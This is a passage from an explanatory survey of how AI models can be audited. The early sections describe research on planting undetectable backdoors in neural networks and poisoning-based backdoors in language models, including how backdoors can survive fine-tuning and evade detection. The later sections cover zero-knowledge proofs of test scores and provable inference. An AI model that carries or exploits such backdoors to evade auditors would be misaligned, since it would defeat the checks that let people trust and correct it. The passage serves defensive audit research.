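is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the model's size. A test that flags 95% of the models with backdoors will also flag almost exactly 95% of the clean ones.

The theorem covers only classifiers with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, can't be solved efficiently. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. For a second type, which uses ReLU units, the proof assumes that it is hard to find certain faint patterns in random data. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks trained in the usual way.

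"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves a weaker result about a much wider class of models. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient black-box test will detect it. Without the backdoor's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Examining the weights may well help in this case, because the construction isn't designed to hide the mechanism from someone who can read them.

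Two common defences against backdoors have gaps. An auditor might ask the developer to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, but this doesn't rule out backdoors hidden even from someone with the weights, unless someone also vouches for the random numbers used in training. An auditor might also fine-tune the model to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but is unchanged by ordinary gradient training, so a backdoor of the more general kind can survive fine-tuning. The auditor would presumably notice that training had no effect, but this alone would not show whether there was a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far backdoors hidden even from someone with the weights can be made to survive fine-tuning.

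In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a similar result for networks with many layers. The first layer must again consist of fixed random numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. This backdoor instead lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. For suitable network sizes, even a test with unlimited computing power could barely tell models with the backdoor from models without it.

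Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors. Someone without the key can find changes to the input that work even better than those the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power. They cite a 2024 extension to some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

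Many backdoors studied in language models are planted more simply, by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on such examples, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on a similar set of examples and obtain a model that has learned the rule about equally well. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too complicated to learn from examples, because the original model couldn't learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this result.

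The theorem requires labelled examples, which is a problem for an auditor. Someone who has thousands of inputs marked "trigger" or "not a trigger" already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko says that white-box access doesn't by itself supply such examples, which have to come from attacks on the model or from investigations after something has gone wrong. The theorem is therefore much more useful to a defender who has caught an attacker and wants to block every other trigger than to an auditor who has to decide whether an apparently normal model is safe.

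### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People might be able to remove a backdoor from a model even if they can't detect it. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem, compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the idea works for some tasks.

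For example, suppose a user wants to double 700 with Network B and suspects that the network has a fault, but doesn't know where. Instead of entering 700, the user picks a random number, say 300, and enters 1,000 (700 + 300) and 300. The outputs are 2,000 and 600, and the difference is 1,400, which is correct. Entering 700 directly would have given 1,405. The method fails only if one of the two random-looking inputs hits the fault, so the user can repeat it with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

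This works because doubling is linear, so twice 1,000 minus twice 300 must equal twice 700. The user needs to know only that the task is linear and that the network is usually right. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire cleaned model. The guarantee is that the cleaned answers will be accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, though an individual answer can still be wrong.

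A customer could use any of these methods through an ordinary interface, without access to the weights. But the methods require a known mathematical structure in the correct answers, and nobody has identified one for answering medical questions or refusing to help with a cyberattack. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. Until then, an auditor of a language model can report faults found by searching the weights, but can't certify that a dishonest developer left no backdoor.

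## Proving a test score without revealing the weights

An auditor needs the weights to search them for faults, but not to confirm a test score. A developer can keep its weights secret and still prove that its model answered 80% of a set of exam questions correctly, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer. The proof covers only those questions. Whether the score will hold on others depends on who chose the test questions and when, and most of the published schemes researchers have examined leave room for abuse in that choice.

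### Committing to a model

The developer starts by publishing a commitment to its weights, which works like a sealed envelope. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. The developer picks a long random number ρ, joins it to the weights W, and publishes

com = H(W, ρ)

Luck and colleagues write that a commitment must be binding, so that nobody can feasibly find two different sets of weights that match it. It must also be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the weights.

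The random number keeps the weights hidden. Suppose the developer of network B, the toy network that fails only at 700, published a plain hash of its four output weights, 2, 5, −10 and 5. An outsider who knew that each weight was a whole number between −10 and 10 could hash all 21^4 = 194,481 combinations on a laptop in about a second and find the match. If the developer includes a 256-bit random number in the hash, the outsider has to guess that as well, which is infeasible.

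A commitment doesn't show whether the weights are any good. The developer could commit to a file that isn't a model at all, and nobody would know until it had to prove something about the contents. The developer can also freely change anything left out of the commitment. The earlier claim about model M covered its system prompt and filters as well as its weights, so the developer would have to commit to all three.

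### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

For most of history, a mathematical proof was a list of steps that anyone could read. According to lecture notes from MIT, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff realised in the mid-1980s that such a proof could not be zero-knowledge, and they proposed proofs that take the form of a conversation.

Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

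This small example has all three properties of a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the proof succeeds.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the proof succeeds only with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Ben knew each correct answer before Ana gave it, because he had done the swapping. He could have written out the whole conversation without her, so it can't have taught him anything else.

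In a model audit, the developer plays Ana's part and the auditor plays Ben's. The commitment, the questions and the claimed score are public, and the weights and ρ are secret. The developer proves that it has weights that match the commitment and produce this score. Cryptographers express the word "has" through a stronger property, knowledge soundness. Suppose a developer's program passes the check with probability p(pass). Then some efficient procedure that can run and rerun the program must be able to extract suitable weights from it with probability

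p(extract) ≥ p(pass) − κ

where κ is negligible. No auditor ever runs this procedure. The point is that a program with no suitable weights inside it can pass with probability κ at most.

Ben's conversation with Ana would not convince anyone else, because the two of them could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. To produce one proof that convinces everybody, a developer can use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the auditor's random choices with a hash of everything the developer has sent so far. The developer can't steer these choices, because changing any message changes the hash unpredictably. As Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, the result is a self-contained proof that anyone can check.

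### Turning a network into arithmetic

Most modern proof systems handle only addition and multiplication in a finite field. This means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and results wrap around after p − 1, as hours do on a clock. With p = 10,007, for example, −10 becomes 9,997. For the input 702, network B has activations 702, 3, 2 and 1, and its output is

2·702 + 5·3 + 9,997·2 + 5·1 = 21,418

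Subtracting 10,007 twice leaves 1,404, which is the right answer. Real systems use far larger primes so that ordinary results never wrap around by accident.

Real weights are mostly fractions, which need more work. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe how their system, ZKAudit, deals with them. It multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds, so with a factor of 4,096, the weight 0.37 becomes 1,516. The product of two such numbers contains the factor twice, so the system has to divide by 4,096 after each multiplication, and a finite field has no ordinary division. The developer therefore supplies the result of each division and proves it by multiplying. To show that a/c rounds to b, it also supplies a remainder r and proves that

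2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 18/5, which is 3.6, b is 4 and r is 1, and both sides equal 41. Always rounding down would be simpler but much less accurate. One small image classifier scored 59.1% with rounding down and 70.4% with rounding to the nearest integer.

ReLU is not a sum or a product, so the developer uses a public table that lists every permitted input with its output, such as 3 with 3 and −2 with 0. The developer then proves that each ReLU input and output in its calculation appear as a pair in the table. More precise arithmetic needs larger tables. In ZKAudit, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 4,096 and 328 seconds with a factor of 32,768.

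The proof applies to an integer surrogate, a whole-number version of the model. If customers use the original model, some of its answers may differ from the surrogate's. The loss of accuracy can be small. On three sets of images, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' whole-number models scored 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than ordinary ones.

### Checking a result without repeating the work

An auditor who repeated the whole calculation would need the weights and a lot of computing power. Checking a result can take much less work than calculating it. For example, Freivalds' algorithm checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, with much less work than multiplying them. Most of the work in a large neural network is multiplying matrices of weights by matrices of activations.

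Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a dishonest developer claims that the last number in C is 51. The auditor picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5), and multiplies each matrix by r instead of multiplying A by B.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B·r | 5·2 + 6·5 and 7·2 + 8·5 | 40 and 54 |
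| A·(B·r) | 1·40 + 2·54 and 3·40 + 4·54 | 148 and 336 |
| True C·r | 19·2 + 22·5 and 43·2 + 50·5 | 148 and 336 |
| False C·r | 19·2 + 22·5 and 43·2 + 51·5 | 148 and 341 |

The false product gives 341 where it should give 336, so the auditor rejects it. The auditor would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. In general, if the auditor picks each random number from N possibilities, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/N, which is negligible in a large finite field.

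For matrices this small, the check takes more multiplications than computing the product in the ordinary way, 12 instead of 8. But for two n by n matrices, the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications and the check takes only 3n². When n is 4,096, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

The auditor must pick r after the developer has stated its answer. A developer who knew that r would be (2, 5) could change the first row of C from (19, 22) to (24, 20). Both rows give 148 when multiplied by r, so the false product would pass. The same principle determines whether a certified test score is meaningful.

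Freivalds' check requires the auditor to have both matrices, so it can't be used when one of them contains secret weights. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement for nearly all of the work. It resembles the earlier method in which the developer states a total for each half of a list and the auditor picks one half to follow. That method can miss an error in the half the auditor doesn't follow, whereas in sumcheck the auditor follows a random mixture of both halves.

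Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 2. The developer claims that the total is 10 and that the halves add up to 4 and 6. The auditor picks a random number r, say 5, and both sides replace the two halves with (1 − r) times the first plus r times the second. The list becomes

−4·3 + 5·4 = 8 and −4·1 + 5·2 = 6

and the claimed total becomes −4·4 + 5·6 = 14, which is correct. The claim about four numbers is now a claim about two, and another round would leave just one. If the developer had claimed a total of 11, with halves of 4 and 7, the new claim would be 19 instead of 14. A false claim stays false in each round unless the auditor happens to pick one particular value of r. A list of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds, and ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* points out that the auditor needs to know nothing about the list until the final check.

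Each unit in a network adds up products of weights and activations, so the developer can use sumcheck to prove those sums. The messages are slightly longer than in the example because the sums contain products. Sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's results into two claims, one about a random mixture of that layer's weights and one about a random mixture of the previous layer's activations. The developer and auditor repeat this for each layer, from the output back to the input, which the auditor can check directly. To prove the claims about the weights, the developer uses a polynomial commitment, which lets it reveal one random mixture of the committed numbers and prove that the mixture is correct. The developer masks the values it sends with extra random numbers, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

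### A certified evaluation, step by step

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined these parts into a working system for certifying test scores. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no conversation. The system works as follows:

1. **Commit.** The developer converts the model into arithmetic and publishes a hash of the weights. It also generates a large proving key, which it uses to make proofs, and a small verification key, which anyone can use to check them.
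2. **Run.** The model answers the test questions in the ordinary way, and the developer records each question and answer.
3. **Prove.** For each question, the developer proves that weights matching the published hash produce the recorded answer.
4. **Publish.** The developer releases the proofs and the score.
5. **Prove again later.** A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the model with the same hash produces it.

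The developer can publish the proof for every answer, which lets outsiders calculate other figures from the same results. They might find, for example, that a face recognition model with a good overall score does much worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead make one more proof, which confirms that all the others are valid and reveals only the score. This protects the model better, but outsiders can no longer look for faults that don't show up in the overall score.

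A proof takes much longer to make than an answer, so South and colleagues suggest giving customers answers immediately and proving them afterwards, at random or when someone objects. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because a late proof shows only that the committed model can produce the answer. A cheaper model that happens to give the same answer may have produced the one the customer received.

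These are some of the costs that South and colleagues measured in 2024:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
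| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights. The language model had a quarter as many weights as the image generator but took about 20 times as long to prove, at 46 minutes for a single token. At that rate, one machine would have taken about 15 months to prove one-token answers to the 14,042 questions in the general knowledge test MMLU. Newer methods can handle far larger language models.

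This system and ZKAudit both use proof software called halo2. It lays out the whole calculation in a grid, turns the columns into polynomials, and checks the rules of arithmetic at a random point, rather than using sumcheck. Two different polynomials of degree ten million can agree at no more than ten million points. The random point is drawn from a field of more than 10^70 numbers, so a false grid almost never passes.

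The version of halo2 that both teams used also depends on a trusted setup, which calculates a set of public values from a secret random number. Anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. By 2024, more than 75 participants had contributed randomness to these values, and the setup is secure if at least one of them destroyed their contribution. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that another version needs no trusted setup but produces larger proofs.

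Ways to check a model with less computation include secure hardware and proving only a random sample of its answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compared these with full zero-knowledge proofs and concluded that full proofs are the right choice for on-demand audits, where the other methods can't match their guarantees.

### Proving how a model was trained

ZKAudit extends the method to claims about training, such as "we did not train on the test questions". The developer publishes a commitment to every training example. It then proves each step of training, from either random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. If the proofs are valid, the final weights came only from the committed examples and that starting point.

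The developer must also use a public source of random numbers to order the examples. Otherwise it could choose an order that secretly changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs, even if every example is harmless.

After training, an auditor can send the developer any function F of the data and weights. The developer calculates the result and proves that it used the committed data and weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several such audits and estimated the cost from the price of rented computers:

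- **Copyright.** The developer proves that no training image closely resembles a copyright holder's image. For a classifier trained on 1,020 pictures of flowers, this cost $108.
- **Censorship.** The developer proves how highly a film recommender ranks a particular film compared with others. An estimate to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and one to within a single point cost $10.59.
- **Effect of a change.** The developer trains the recommender twice, with one difference, and proves how the results differ. This cost $8,456, or about nine months of computing on one machine.

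Checking a single proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. The comparison favours the proofs, since the recommender had only about a million weights and a large company may run many far bigger models.

ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say that it does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training examples. A developer can therefore prove that it followed every agreed training step even if it chose the examples in bad faith.

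### How a valid proof can certify a bad model

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed how much damage a dishonest choice of training data can do. Their example is an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company saves money whenever the model denies a claim, but it has to prove to an auditor that the model is accurate. The auditor gives the company past claims with the correct decisions, and the company then commits to a model and proves its accuracy on those claims.

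The proof concerns the model's error rate on the audit set S, which contains n claims:

error on S = (number of wrong answers in S)/n

The auditor cares about the model's error rate on claims it has not yet seen:

true error = probability that the model is wrong on a new claim drawn from the distribution D

If someone draws S at random from D without reference to the model, the model's error on S will usually be close to its error on D, and the auditor can calculate how close. But if the company sees S before it settles on a model, the two errors can be almost unrelated. Network B is a small example, since it doubles every number on a list that leaves out 700. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the stated error on S is correct.

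Luck and colleagues trained models on data chosen with knowledge of the audit set. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. In another, models treated men and women almost identically on the audit set but almost completely differently elsewhere. A simulated insurer could keep its denial rate on the audit set close to an honest model's while denying nearly every other claim.

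A proof of honest training would not have exposed these models, because only the data was dishonest. Statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit set did not detect the deception either. Luck and colleagues prove that a developer can always pass one common test of this kind, and they think other tests are unlikely to do much better.

The strongest results are for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary and shows a smaller effect. On American employment data, networks averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues did not test large language models, but a developer could inflate a language model's score more simply by training it on the test questions. South and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that a developer could build a model to do well on a particular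 benchmark, serve that same model to customers, and pass every check.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed, because the developer chooses or influences the data behind the certificate. The other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their designers suggest as an option. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the paper, had helped write two of the vulnerable schemes. The paper does not claim that any of the cryptography is broken. The proofs are valid, but they prove less than an auditor wants to know. Paris, Moon and Guo criticise this kind of gap more generally.

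Three schemes resist the attack. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case, so it needs no audit set. OATH also checks the model on customers' real queries. In a 2022 design by Daniel Kang and three colleagues, all of whom later worked on ZKAudit, the developer commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both put down a deposit before the customer reveals the questions. The developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

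### Committing first and drawing the questions afterwards

In Freivalds' check, the auditor picks the random numbers only after the developer has stated its answer. Luck and colleagues' repair applies the same order to certification in general.

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n new examples independently from the distribution D and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error on these examples is at most t + δ, where t is the permitted error and δ is a margin for chance.
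4. The auditor accepts the model if the proof is valid, and does not use the examples for another audit.

The developer may know D and may have trained its model on millions of other examples from D. But it must not know which examples the auditor will draw until the commitment prevents it from changing the model.

Luck and colleagues prove two guarantees about this procedure. A model whose true error is at most t will pass, except with a small probability. A model whose true error is above t + 2δ will fail, except with a small probability, even if the developer cheats in any feasible way. Each of these probabilities is at most

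2·exp(−2nδ²)

apart from the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. For the insurer, suppose the permitted error is 5% and the auditor draws 10,000 new claims with δ = 0.02. The model passes if it gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error of 5% or less then passes at least 99.9% of the time, and a model with a true error above 9% fails at least 99.9% of the time. Between 5% and 9%, it could go either way. With 40,000 claims and δ = 0.01, the upper limit falls to 7%.

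An auditor needs most of those claims to tell good models from slightly worse ones, but could use very few to expose a model that is right only 30% of the time. Such a model's chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 new claims right is below one in ten million.

For rare faults, this formula requires far more examples than necessary. Distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% from one of 1% would take about 295,000 requests, even if the auditor accepted a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The rule worked out earlier for model M, which allows up to 17 harmful answers in 2,550 requests, does nearly as well with under a hundredth of the requests. The auditor can use that rule instead, because the theorem covers any test whose chances of passing a bad model and failing a good one are known.

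Certifying fairness takes more data because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. If the permitted gap between men's and women's approval rates is two percentage points, 40,000 new applications from each group are enough to show with high confidence that the true gap is at most six points. A few hundred applications from the smaller group are too few for a useful guarantee at this precision.

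The main practical difficulty is the need for new data. An audit normally reveals the examples to the developer, who could fit the next model to them. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The auditor can collect new examples each time, use further cryptography to keep the examples hidden during the audit, or keep checking the model on customers' queries. A public benchmark with a fixed set of questions can't support this kind of certificate, even if the developer proves its score.

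As with the simpler test of model M, the guarantees cover a single attempt and only inputs drawn from D.

An auditor cannot draw a fresh audit set for every property. One of the vulnerable schemes certifies that a developer used a training method designed to protect the people in its data. The developer can follow the method exactly and still choose data that weakens the protection. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, so the developer could prove that every record came from a different person. They have not worked out how to do this efficiently or shown that it would stop every attack of this kind.

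## What it takes to prove the outputs of a large language model

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 weights. By November 2026, a single graphics chip could prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in a minute and a half. The newer proofs still take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as generating the answers they certify. They also differ in what they prove, and some cover only one token of an answer.

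### Why language models are hard to prove

The first problem is the amount of computation. A model with 32 billion weights does roughly 32 billion multiplications for each token, or about 130 trillion for a text of 4,096 tokens. Sumcheck handles most of these efficiently because they belong to matrix products, but the steps between those products take more work to prove. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, for the open model Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover (the software that makes the proof) has to commit to about 600 billion intermediate numbers and look up about 700 billion values in tables. This is too much to fit in the machine's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates what it could not store.

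Many of these numbers come from attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. For each token, a layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by every earlier token's key to get scores, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs to score, and one of 16,384 tokens has about 134 million. The model repeats this work many times in each layer.

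Turning scores into shares takes the exponential function, which the prover has to look up in a public table, as ZKAudit does for ReLU.

Arithmetic in a finite field wraps around at a prime, so two different numbers can count as the same. With the small prime 10,007, a developer whose network outputs 1,400 could claim an output of 11,407. Older systems avoid this with enormous primes, which slow every step. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which fits in a single computer word, but it then needs a proven upper limit on every quantity to rule out wrapping. The number of lookups can also wrap. The proof counts how often each table entry occurs, and if a false entry occurred a number of times equal to the prime, its count would be zero. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion.

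The last difficulty is floating-point arithmetic, in which computers keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and one changed token can change all the text after it.

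Someone who knew the exact hardware, software and batch of requests could reproduce these differences, but customers have none of that information. A proof also needs a single correct result for every calculation, so most provers replace the model with a surrogate that uses integer arithmetic.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, a system called zkLLM brought zero-knowledge proofs to language models of a useful size. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, table lookups for the non-linear steps and a special protocol for attention. Anchuri and colleagues put its proving time at around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights. That was a third of the time South and colleagues' system had needed for a model about 50,000 times smaller, though on different hardware. zkLLM was still far too slow for everyday use. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable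 Inference of LLMs* described such checks as thousands of times slower than running the model.

In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model on one Nvidia H100 chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable labelled its figures alpha results and had released nothing that outsiders could run to check them.

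FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, came with its code. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it on 2 November. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its parts, so the prover has to deal with only about 17 billion weights per token. It works like this:

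1. The provider converts the model into whole-number arithmetic and commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Customers download 6.5 MB of data about the commitment.
2. The model answers requests in the usual way.
3. The prover later runs through each text again and makes the proof. All the tokens already exist by then, so it can process them together instead of one after another, and it can handle 24 requests at once.
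4. The customer checks the proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one earlier system had also proved Maverick's output, but needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number in a full batch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it uses 72 times the chip time of ordinary inference on average, and 94 times when the ordinary server is at its busiest.

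The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the prover reads, not the tokens of the answer it certifies. Solberg says a FlashProve proof covers one token by default, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method that happens to share the model's name, reports that one such token takes 58.8 seconds when the prover handles a single request and about nine seconds in a batch of 24. At the batched rate, certifying every token of a 500-token answer separately would take up to 77 minutes of one chip's time.

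FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer at once, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. Neither setting checks that the provider drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which is how most services produce answers. A provider could also cut an answer short and still give the customer a valid proof of the shortened answer.

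Hiding the weights limits how often a provider can use one commitment. Random numbers mask the committed data, but each proof opens a few places in it, and the masking is used up after 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests. A service that handled 100 million requests a day and proved one token for each would need a new commitment every four hours and more than 10,000 chips just for the proofs.

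Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that the proofs use hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand attacks by quantum computers. This type of proof also avoids the trusted setup that South and colleagues' system needed.

Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wanted stronger evidence than they could get by reading Claude's code. They proved that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. FlashProve also has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean that accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare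 them by hand.

The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. An error in it can't make a false statement pass, because the customer's own software checks the proofs, but it could leak information about the model's weights. The provider therefore bears most of the risk from such errors.

### Sable

Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, proves much more about each answer. One proof covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and any random draws used to choose tokens. The random numbers come partly from a value the customer chooses, so the provider can't keep drawing until it gets an answer it likes. Sable can handle texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

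On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. Proving four such texts together takes 253 seconds, and a single text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. The 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices for rented chips, while running the model costs about a seventh of a cent.

| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
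| Model | Up to 13 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Proving time | About 15 minutes | 58.8 s for a 1,024-token text, or about 9 s each in a batch of 24 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Multiple of ordinary inference | Thousands | 72 to 94 | 41 to 50 |
| Proof size | Short | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) |
| Weights hidden | Yes | Yes | No |
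| What the proof covers | One inference, with approximate non-linear steps | By default, the top choice for one next token | The whole answer, including random draws and where it stops |

Each of Sable's proofs reveals exact facts about the weights, such as the value of a random mixture of them, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Four different mixtures would usually be enough to work out the four output weights of network B, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of Qwen2.5-32B's. This leakage doesn't matter for a model whose weights are already public, so Sable suits an auditor who wants to check whether a hosting company runs the open model it advertises. The auditor can also recompute the commitment from the public weights, which rules out a commitment to some other model. However, when the prover handles several customers' texts together, the proof reveals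 all their prompts to everyone who checks it.

A 141 MB proof is too large to send with every answer. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, with a proof of only 6.9 KB per layer, but proving one layer takes 43 seconds, and the tests used small models.

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer, because an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests. If an auditor picks 59 past answers at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. At Sable's price for 4,096 tokens, 59 proofs cost less than $4. The auditor has to choose the answers after the provider has given them and count a missing proof as a failure.

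### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of an integer surrogate of the language model. Solberg compared the surrogate of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on a standard set of Wikipedia text and found that they gave different tokens the highest score at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the top token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

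At 86.3% agreement, the two models would give the same first 20 tokens only about 5% of the time if disagreements were equally likely at every position. They probably agree more often on text they write themselves, which tends to be more predictable than an encyclopedia, and many disagreements are presumably between two words that would do equally well. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the surrogates of two similar models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher for the surrogate of Qwen2.5-32B than for the original, while ordinary rounding to 8 bits raised it by only 0.7%.

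An auditor can be misled by combining evidence about two different models. Suppose the original version of model M gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests. The auditor tests that version, and the provider later proves that each answer to customers came from the surrogate. Both pieces of evidence may be sound, but nobody has measured the surrogate's rate of harmful answers. A loss of 1.7 points on a mathematics test may not matter much, but an increase of half a percentage point in harmful answers would double M's rate.

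The provider can avoid the problem by using the surrogate for everything, including the auditor's tests. Solberg wrote software that serves Sable's surrogate exactly as the proof describes it. With one request at a time, it generates text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version. With 32 at once, it runs at 79% of that version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. A provider that won't accept the slowdown can keep serving the original, but it can't prove an honest answer when the two models choose different tokens.

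A valid proof also does not show that the committed weights are a real model of the advertised size, a finding known as Hollow-LLM. Similarly, a proof about network A would not show that three of its four middle units do nothing.

### Proofs that check a random sample

A provider can avoid most of the computing a proof requires by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues proposed a simple version in March 2026. The provider commits to all the activations from one run of the model. The customer picks one output at random and checks it against the units that feed into it. The customer then picks one of those units, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

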